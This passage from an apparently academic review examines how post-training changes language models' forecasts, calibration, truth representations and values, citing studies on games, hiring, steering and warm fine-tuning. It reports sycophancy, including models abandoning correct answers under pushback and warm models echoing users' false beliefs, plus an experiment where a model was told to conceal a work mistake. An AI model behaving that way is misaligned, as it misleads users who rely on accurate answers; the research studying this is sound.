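For each decision, the model read the rules and the history of the game so far. Shapira and colleagues treated the probabilities it gave to possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", as its forecast. They then calculated how closely each model's forecasts correlated with the players' decisions, and counted which model in each pair did better. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the available decisions, or in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3.

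| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, their median lead in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but 0.11 in the repeated matrix games.

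Base models still won when both kinds of model received the same prompt format, by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and by 5.3 to 1 with the conversation format, which the base models had never trained on. The earlier difference in format might have favoured the base models, which received plain text while the post-trained models received the conversation format they were used to. A post-trained model might also have taken "accept or reject" as a question about what it should do, so Shapira and colleagues tried other wordings in the bargaining and price games. With one that asked the model to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons.

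The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games, where people choose once and have no history with their opponent, and by 2.2 to 1 on choices between pairs of lotteries, where there is no opponent. The same reversal appeared within the bargaining game, where post-trained models won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions and base models won 82 to 4 on later ones.

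Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias. Raters approve of cooperative and fair answers, so the exponential tilt takes probability away from bluffing, retaliation and grudges, which matter more as a game goes on. The same shift improves predictions where people play close to the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, the correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for people's choices, compared with an average of 0.41 for the post-trained models' forecasts and 0.28 for the base models'. Shapira and colleagues also argue that if post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge, it should have made their forecasts worse everywhere.

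This last argument is convincing, but the explanation as a whole combines two norms. Raters approve of cooperation, whereas the Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both players to betray each other. Post-trained models also won 57 to 14 on one-shot dilemmas, which a general pull towards what raters approve of doesn't obviously explain. Shapira and colleagues mention that post-training may also strengthen textbook answers, and one-shot games are standard textbook examples. In that case, the advantage would come partly from familiar material.

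The formula for the tilt also limits what a simple bias could do. When there are two options, it changes the log-odds of acceptance by

(r(accept) − r(reject)) / β

If raters favoured acceptance equally in every situation, this amount would be the same each time. The model would overestimate how often people accept, but it would still rank the decisions in the same order, from least to most likely to end in acceptance. The correlation could fall only if many of the probabilities ended up close to 1. For training to change the order, the reward would have to depend on the history, for instance by favouring forgiveness when a real player would retaliate. That is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't measure any rewards.

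The human players were also playing against language models, though none of them knew this for certain. All the pairs were models with downloadable weights, because developers of closed models don't usually release the base versions.

### Who is likely to be hired and who should be

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) ask the same model, in separate prompts, which of two candidates is likely to be picked and which should be. Their Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark has 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. The two candidates in each scenario have identical qualifications but differ in race and usually also in gender, social class or age. Candidate A comes from a historically advantaged group, and candidate B from one that has faced discrimination.

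A separate language model classified each answer as favouring A, favouring B or treating them equally. On a sample of 720 answers, a human annotator who couldn't see the classifications agreed with 98.8 per cent of them. The separation score is

share of "should" answers that are equal − share of "likely" answers that are equal

In criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the two people equally in every "should" answer but in only 5 per cent of its forecasts, so it scored 0.95. GPT-5.5 treated them equally in all of its "should" answers and forecasts, so it scored zero.

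| Model | Average of six areas | Criminal justice | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.43 | 0.96 | −0.07 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.44 |

The negative scores come largely from the wording of the prompts. In all the hiring and housing scenarios and a few of the education ones, the "should" prompt ended with an instruction that the model must select one candidate, which the "likely" prompt lacked. GPT-5.5 forecast an equal chance in all 150 hiring scenarios, but when instructed to choose, it chose someone in 66 of them. Without the instruction, its average score rose to 0.02.

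GPT-5.5's score near zero may reflect a leak, in which the model applies a rule about how employers should behave to a question about how they do behave. The benchmark can't confirm this, because it doesn't compare the forecasts with real outcomes. If employers choose A over an equally qualified B 55 times in 100, "about equally likely" is close to the truth for any single pair, and closer than a confident prediction that A will be hired. Bhargava and colleagues accept that declining to predict may sometimes be reasonable caution. The score also doesn't depend on which candidate a forecast favours. In education, three of the models, including Opus 4.6, more often predicted that B would do better than A, and this counted towards separation just as much as the reverse. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the differences between models.

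The scores are sensitive to single words. In a test with simpler prompts, Bhargava and colleagues removed the word "likely" and left only "in the real world" to ask for a forecast. The average for GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.51 to 0.06. Removing "should" made almost no difference, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision maker. No model's average changed sign, but the ranking changed, so Bhargava and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare models on the same prompts.

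The main experiment always listed candidate A first. Reversing the order left the ranking of the models unchanged and moved their averages by at most 0.15. But when the models had to pick one of two identical candidates, all six tended to pick the one listed first. If we count each choice of A in hiring as +1 and each choice of B as −1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.68 with A first, which on its own would have looked like discrimination against B, and −0.91 with B first. Half the sum, −0.11, is its slight lean towards B, and half the difference, 0.80, is its preference for whoever is listed first.

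People also disagree about whether equal treatment is the right target. Bhargava and colleagues take this target from American anti-discrimination law and from studies in which researchers send employers matching applications. A supporter of affirmative action might say that a fair decision between equally qualified candidates should favour B. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities must benefit the worst off, might agree. Bhargava and colleagues reply that their score is meaningful on either view, because it measures only whether the model treats the two questions differently.

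That reply is only partly right. A model that expects the employer to hire A but would itself hire B has clearly distinguished the two questions. The scenario still adds nothing to its score, because neither of its answers is "equal". In Bhargava and colleagues' opening example, for instance, Opus 4.6 predicts that A will get an interview for a technician's job and then selects B. Opus favoured different candidates under the two questions in 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, partly because of the order in which the candidates appeared, yet its hiring score was only 0.12. A better test would ask for the probability that A is chosen and compare it with the rate found in the studies of real employers.

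### Samples that drift towards an ideal

An earlier experiment looked for norms in answers to a seemingly neutral request for a typical example. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called "glubbing" so that GPT-4 couldn't know anything about it. They gave the model a hundred people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and attached a grade from A+ to D− to each number. They then asked it either to give the average or to pick a sample number of hours.

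If A is the average the model reports, S is its sample and I is the ideal, the drift is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. When longer hours got better grades, the model's mean answers were 44.94 for the average and 46.72 for the sample, so α was 1.78. When shorter hours got better grades, the mean answers were 44.99 for the average and 36.50 for the sample, so α was 8.49. When the middle of the range got the best grades, the mean answer for the sample was 44.95, and there was almost no drift.

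The model reported the average correctly every time, so the drift wasn't due to an error about the average. But the model may have misinterpreted the request. A person given a list of graded numbers and told to pick one might well assume they should pick a good one.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested 500 real quantities. For television, they asked GPT-4 how many hours a day a person watches on average, how many would be ideal, and just how many hours a person watches. Of the 444 quantities that gave usable results, 304 (68 per cent) had an answer to the last question that was on the same side of the average as the ideal, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They ran the same test on five pairs of base and post-trained Llama models.

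| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

Post-training increased the drift in every pair, but most of the base models already had a good deal of it. For the largest Llama 3 model, the base version was 23 points above chance, and post-training added only five more. This is a problem for the simple proposal that values come from post-training. We should expect this result if Millikan is right that people's thoughts about "what one does" often combine a description with a rule, since base models learn from what people write.

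A skewed distribution could also explain the result, without involving values. A few people who watch television all day raise the average, so most people watch less than the average. If the ideal is also below the average, an accurate answer about what is typical will fall on the ideal's side, and the rate expected by chance will be above 50 per cent. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because its numbers were symmetrical around the mean, so it is better evidence of a real pull towards the ideal, though its request was ambiguous.

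If the pull is real, it could harm people who rely on a model's estimates. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate differed from the average it reported separately in the direction of the ideal, which was usually a shorter time. A hospital that used these estimates to plan discharges would tend to expect patients to recover too soon. People show a similar drift in psychological experiments, but the model's drift barely correlated with theirs in direction or size.

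### Confidence after post-training

A leak could also affect how confident a model is in its answers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was much worse after post-training. Shapira and colleagues cite other work from 2022 and 2023 in which calibration got worse during tuning.

This loss doesn't require any norm except getting the answer right. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and that answer A is correct for 70 per cent of them and answer B for the other 30 per cent. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, so that the expected reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the old probabilities by exp(7) and exp(3). The new odds of A against B are

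(0.7 / 0.3) × exp(4) ≈ 127

The model now gives A a probability of over 99 per cent, though A is still correct only 70 per cent of the time. This is a better policy, because always answering A earns more reward than sometimes answering B, but it is a badly overconfident forecast. Damani and colleagues' combined reward prevented much of this loss of calibration, so the GPT-4 result doesn't show that post-training must ruin it.

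Newer studies test whether models can produce varied answers in the right proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78 per cent of its answers were 42. When they told it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model had evidently used the instruction, but it treated the more likely option as the right answer.

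Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives 0.3. They tracked the average error on five such tasks during the training of Olmo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI.

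| Stage of Olmo 2 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After imitation | 0.32 |
| After preference training | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 0.44 |

Additional training alone isn't enough to cause this. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary material had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original and 0.54 for the post-trained version. The error also depended on how much post-training changed the parameters. When Jang and colleagues applied only part of that change, the error was smaller than in the released model, and when they increased the change by a quarter, it was larger.

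Few people would call 42 the ideal number from 1 to 100, so this is better described as a habit of giving a single best answer than as a leak of values. The error increased after imitation alone, which shows that the habit doesn't depend on rewards. It may also explain some of the difference between base and post-trained models in Sivaprasad and colleagues' results. If most people watch less television than the average, a model that always gives the most common value will fall on the same side of the average as the ideal more often than one that gives varied answers.

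### Whether acting well means predicting badly

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that a model must lose some predictive ability to act well. They tested Llama 2 and OLMo before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, using nine collections of text that included Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories and conversations with assistants. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

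The post-trained models predicted the texts less well than their base models, even when the texts were conversations with assistants. Li and colleagues then trained both versions further on each collection of texts to see whether the ability was still there and easy to recover, but the base models stayed ahead. The post-trained models were also worse at ranking the possible next tokens. Overconfidence alone would not have changed the ranking, so it can't fully explain their worse predictions.

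To find out what the models had gained in exchange, Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. The post-trained models repeated many of the same phrases in the same order in their answers to a given prompt. For a typical prompt, one phrase of about ten words appeared in about 60 of the 100 answers. Li and colleagues call such phrases anchor spans and suggest they work like an outline. When the post-trained models continued their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

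They argue that the trade-off is fundamental because a network with a fixed capacity can't be both the best possible agent and the best possible predictor. Planning a long, coherent answer is easier if the agent can rely on what it will write later, so a good agent makes its own future output predictable. But a good predictor of other people's documents has to preserve all the uncertainty in those documents.

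Part of this is clearly right, since in any one context, a single set of next-token probabilities can't be both a firm plan and a forecast that spreads probability over several outcomes. But a network could in principle plan when asked for an essay and forecast when asked for a forecast. Li and colleagues doubt that prompting alone could make a base model a good agent, because prompts almost never fully specify what the user wants. That objection is weaker against prompting an agent to forecast, because "give the percentage of people who will choose each option" leaves much less open than "write a helpful answer".

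Jang and colleagues tried requests of this kind. When they asked GPT-4o to describe a distribution instead of sampling from it, the average error on their five artificial tasks fell from 0.52 to 0.03. Describing the distribution was easy because the instructions stated it, so the model only had to repeat it. A harder test used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. The model first answered each question in the roles of 100 people who varied in race, sex, age, education, income and party, and the resulting distributions had an average error of 0.46 against the real survey results. When Jang and colleagues asked directly for the percentage of people who would give each answer, the error fell to 0.22. That is still a large error, but the model evidently had information about public opinion that its role-played answers didn't reflect.

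This affects how we should read the results on repeated games. Shapira and colleagues used the probability of the next word as the forecast, which let them compare base and post-trained models in the same way. In a post-trained model, the probability of "accept" may reflect the habit of giving a single best answer, even when the model is asked to predict what a human would do. The model might forecast better if it could state a percentage. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities are good guides to their other answers, though that shows only that the models are consistent. The habit can't fully explain the results on repeated games, because the same method favoured post-trained models when people made only one move. Until someone asks these models for percentages in the later rounds, we can't tell how much of their disadvantage comes from lost knowledge about how people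 retaliate and how much comes from knowledge they still have but don't show in a one-word answer.

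## Where facts and values are represented in the network

A one-word answer may not reveal everything a model knows, so researchers also look for facts and values in its activations. If post-training changes only what a model does with its knowledge, the activations that represent that knowledge should be similar before and after. The clearest comparisons use simple facts, such as which country a city is in.

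### Finding a truth direction

To find a truth direction, a researcher gives the model a list of true statements and a list of false ones, and records the activations h at one layer, usually for the last token of each statement. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

t = (mean of h for true statements) − (mean of h for false statements)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and they averaged (5, 2) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then t would be (4, 0), because only the first activation varies with truth. The numbers in t can also serve as the weights of a linear probe that classifies new statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced this probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of such statements along a line, and that this probe identifies the line better than other linear probes do.

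A truth direction may start out as a sign of how reliable a text's author is, which helps a network predict the text whether or not the network has any beliefs of its own. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a single-layer network on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network quickly memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions because a text that already contains several errors will probably contain more. Andreas's network did something similar when it inferred which kind of author had written an encyclopedia article.

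A truth direction doesn't show where in the network a particular fact comes in. For that, researchers use patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. The procedure has three steps:

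1. Run the model on the true statement and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the false statement, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones.
3. Measure log(P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)) to see how far the answer has moved towards TRUE.

If the answer changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating the replacement at every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs, shows which locations affect the answer. Du and colleagues describe these locations as where the model stores its knowledge. But patching finds where the network carries a fact while it processes a sentence, and the parameters that store the fact could be elsewhere.

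### What post-training leaves in place

Du and colleagues made these maps for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before and after post-training. In both versions, patching had a large effect at only three places in the sentence: the subject, the object and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, including one from the post-training data, the maps for the Llama base model and its post-trained versions had correlations between 0.98 and 1.00. The Mistral correlations were 0.97 or higher, with one exception of −0.08. In that case, the post-trained model gave TRUE a probability of 78 per cent even for false statements, so almost any patch seemed to work.

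These correlations overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so large parts match automatically. The Llama maps differed at single points by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same few places mattered each time.

They also patched activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, while those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the base model's way of representing facts and added new ways that the base model couldn't use.

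The truth direction also persisted after post-training. The table gives the percentage of statements in each set that two probes classified correctly from the activations of the post-trained Llama model. Du and colleagues built one probe from that model's own activations and the other from the base model's, using only the other five sets of statements.

| Statements about | Probe from the post-trained model | Probe from the base model |
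|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Where inventors lived | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Various scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe was at most 2.3 points less accurate, and it was more accurate on three of the six sets. Its direction could also change the post-trained model's answers. Adding t to the activations pushed answers towards TRUE, and subtracting it pushed them towards FALSE. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the effects were 0.66 to 0.90 for the base model's direction and 0.62 to 0.88 for the post-trained model's own.

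Du and colleagues used the same method to find a direction connected with refusing harmful requests, and this one did change with post-training. The base model's refusal direction had little in common with the post-trained model's and was a poor substitute for it. The simple proposal predicts this contrast because, under it, post-training should change what a model is disposed to do but not its picture of the world.

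However, the statements were about cities, animals and Spanish vocabulary, and developers don't train models to hold particular attitudes to these topics. The result might be different for statements about how people bargain or whom employers reject, or after training a model to play a particular character. Also, if a base model already mixed facts with values, post-training could preserve the mixture, so a stable truth direction could still reflect values.

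Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why post-trained models are overconfident. These neurons make a model more or less confident without changing how it ranks the possible next tokens. Largely the same neurons had this role before and after post-training, so the loss of calibration must have another cause.

### Toxic features after preference training

If preference training doesn't erase what a model has learned, it must change how the model uses it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied this in GPT-2 medium, an early model with 355 million parameters. The researchers built a probe that distinguished toxic comments from ordinary ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They found 128 sets of parameters, which they call toxic vectors, that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Each makes insults or obscenities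 more likely when active.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model by direct preference optimisation on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Small changes throughout the network had shifted its activations so that they triggered the toxic vectors less often. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

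Later work supports only part of this account. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, tested GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each model, the researchers gave the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity the activations they would have after preference training, and left the rest of the network unchanged. This produced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the full reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same kind of layer. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the reduction was the net result of many opposing changes.

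The toxic features survive, but no small group of neurons contains the new norm. This fits the mathematics of preference training, which doesn't require a separate component for the reward. It also fits the third test for direction of fit, which concerns how the rest of a system uses a state. A model needs to represent what insults are like to recognise one in a user's message. Preference training can leave that descriptive state unchanged while weakening its connection to what the model writes.

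### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

The evidence so far suggests that models represent facts and norms fairly separately, but *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports a case in which they don't. The study tested whether models distinguish a morally good action from a grammatically good sentence and an economically valuable object. We use the word "good" for all three, but only the first calls for a moral judgement. Whether a sentence follows the rules of English and what an object costs are descriptive questions.

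The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, such as "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life." They made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. One version of the kidney sentence was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." Separate groups of people rated the sentences for morality and grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.05, so people judged morality separately from grammar.

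Many models did worse. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen gave a grammar rating of 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water, but −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which has no errors.

Morality distorted Gemma's judgements of grammar, but bad grammar hardly affected its judgements of morality. Gemma's grammar ratings correlated at 0.80 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.40 with people's moral ratings. Its moral ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's moral ratings and almost not at all with people's grammar ratings.

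To test ratings of economic value, Cho and colleagues paired the same 17 actions with objects at four price levels. For example, a speaker donating a kidney notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one sentence and a $7,500 Omega in another. The table shows how closely each model's ratings of grammar and economic value followed the right standard and how closely they followed people's moral ratings of the actions.

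| Model | Grammar: with people's grammar ratings | Grammar: with morality | Economic value: with price | Economic value: with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept grammar separate from morality, as did Qwen3 32B. But morality affected the economic ratings of all three. The number of parameters didn't predict the size of the effect, which was similar within each family of models.

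The results on prices are harder to interpret than those on grammar. The models had to rate the economic value of each sentence, and a sentence about saving a life could reasonably get a high rating regardless of the price of the nurse's watch. Cho and colleagues compared these ratings with retail prices but didn't ask people to rate the same sentences, so we don't know whether people would have based their ratings only on the object's price.

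The activations showed a similar overlap. Cho and colleagues found a direction for each kind of value by subtracting averages, as for truth. In the layer of Qwen2.5 7B where the overlap was greatest, the 68 sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. Base models also had significant overlaps, so post-training can't be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads a network to represent good deeds, good sentences and good objects similarly because people call them all "good", and that post-training may reinforce this.

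To test for a causal influence, Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the activations while the models gave their ratings. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this made the grammar ratings more like people's and raised the correlation between the economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Two other models gave consistent results, and ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the sizes of animals, didn't change. This is good evidence that moral information was making the grammar and economic ratings less accurate. The intervention also made the moral ratings less accurate, so it isn't a practical remedy. Cho and colleagues don't know why reversing the moral component worked when removing it had no reliable effect.

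These findings are consistent with those of Du and colleagues. A model can have a stable truth direction for statements about cities and still rate a sentence as less grammatical because it describes an immoral action. But the findings show that a model that states a fact accurately in a neutral sentence may still misjudge it in a morally charged one.

### Steering a trait and checking the facts

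If moral information can distort a judgement of grammar, changing a model's character might also change its answers to factual questions. Researchers can check this by steering a trait and giving the model a knowledge test. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The method uses the description to produce two contrasting groups of activations, then takes the difference between their means.

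Subtracting a persona vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning does not have to change the parameters as much to produce it, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. Preventative steering did better in follow-up experiments in 2025 because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

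Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the test on three models and added measures of safety. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they steered more strongly, but other behaviour changed much more. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B against inventing facts, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72 to 4 per cent, although the model's score for inventing facts fell only to 77 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the steering may largely have undone damage from the fine-tuning data. The result also shows that MMLU is a poor measure of honesty, because a model that readily invents facts in its own answers can still choose the right one from a list.

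Some ways of steering do reduce factual accuracy. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B either to conceal a mistake it had made at work or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion in three ways. One method adds the same amount to every token's activations. The other two change only tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary. The target method moves each of these tokens to a fixed point on the right side, and the proportional method moves a token further the further it is past the boundary. Another model scored the answers for honesty or compassion from 0 to 100.

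| Method | Honesty | MMLU when steering for honesty | Compassion | MMLU when steering for compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82 | 25 | 82 |
| Same amount for every token | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 66 | 75 | 78 |
| Proportional | 62 | 79 | 71 | 82 |

Steering for honesty reduced factual accuracy more than steering for compassion did, which would be strange if it had simply strengthened the model's preference for truth. Herbster and colleagues attribute the largest loss to the position of the boundary. Many tokens in ordinary exam questions fell on the wrong side of it, so the target method steered text that wasn't dishonest. The proportional method moved these tokens only slightly and did much less harm. The loss therefore seems to come from a crude intervention rather than from a change in values that changed the model's beliefs, though the gentlest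 method also restored the least honesty.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared truth with sycophancy. They asked two small models factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Llama 3.2 abandoned 52 per cent of its correct answers and Gemma 3 abandoned 41 per cent. Steering against sycophancy reduced these figures to 25 and 34 per cent and changed the accuracy of the first answers by less than three points. In Gemma, steering along a truth direction from earlier work made both the first and second answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from giving in. Giving a correct answer and keeping it when challenged therefore seem to depend on largely separate mechanisms.

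Results for personality traits are less clear. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted neurons associated with high or low levels of five traits, including extraversion and neuroticism. On average across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings improved instruction-following by 11 to 15 points and worsened performance on a set of reasoning problems, in one case by almost 40 points. The effects on expert-level science questions were less consistent. Since high and low extraversion had similar effects, much of the change probably comes from disturbing the network rather than from personality.

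In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and had nearly disappeared at 14 billion. *Persona Matters* (2026) similarly found that steering traits changed the quality of short school answers about eight times as much in a model with 4 billion parameters as in one with 32 billion. Literary analysis was especially sensitive, while answers to factual science questions hardly changed. Large models can still be affected, though, since the model that lost 16 points on MMLU in Herbster and colleagues' experiment had 70 billion parameters.

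### What a probe can show

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, or doesn't use at that point. Genadi and colleagues built probes on the parts of Gemma 3 that process each token separately, and the best of these identified sycophantic answers with 97 per cent accuracy. Yet steering with such probes increased the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 41 to 44 per cent. Steering worked only in a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Adding Du and colleagues' truth direction did change the model's answers, which is evidence that the model uses it. But those answers were all TRUE or FALSE, and a belief should also affect what a model recommends, infers and does.

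Probes also depend on the statements used to build them. Du and colleagues' probe for the Llama base model was right about 97 per cent of statements on animals but only 77 per cent of those on various scientific facts. True and false statements may also differ in other respects. "The otter is a mammal" is true, but it is also a much more likely sentence than "The giraffe is a crustacean", so a probe that separates the two might be detecting how familiar a sentence is. Cho and colleagues checked for such problems and found that neither the rarity of their sentences nor the fame of the brands explained the link between morality and economic value.

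Probing and steering usually assume that a single direction can represent a property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains when this assumption fails. A steering vector adds the same amount to every input, so it works well if the difference between the two kinds of behaviour points the same way in every example. Suppose the difference is (3, 1) in one example and (−3, 1) in another. Their average is (0, 1), which misses the larger part of both. Truth may also need more than one direction, and Du and colleagues cite a study that used two dimensions to represent it in several models.

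Even if two directions are accurate, we can't work out from them how the properties affect each other. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measured the effects on 67. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested had a significant side effect. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in these effects, partly because similarity is symmetric and the effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. So even if a trait's direction is nearly at right angles to the truth direction, a developer still has to steer the trait and check the model's factual answers.

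## When training a character changes what a model says or represents as true

A wrong factual answer doesn't by itself show what training has changed. Suppose a developer trains a chat model to be kind, and it then tells an anxious user that a changing mole is nothing to worry about. The model may still represent such moles as dangerous and say so on a medical exam question, but reassure someone who is upset. It may have become so reassuring in general that its answers hardly depend on what it represents as true. Or the training may have changed the representation, so that the model treats such moles as harmless in everything it does.

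If language models have beliefs, training a character changes those beliefs only if it changes what the model represents as true. Experimenters can see when a model's answers change, but they need a separate measure to tell whether what it represents as true has changed too.

### Warm models and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a friendlier style makes answers less accurate. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in the style of a close and supportive friend, while keeping every fact the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can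 reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, with the same main result and an additional control.

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. On a trivia question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for a mix-up that had never happened, then named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

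Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, some described the user's relationship with the model, and some gave a wrong answer the user believed, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

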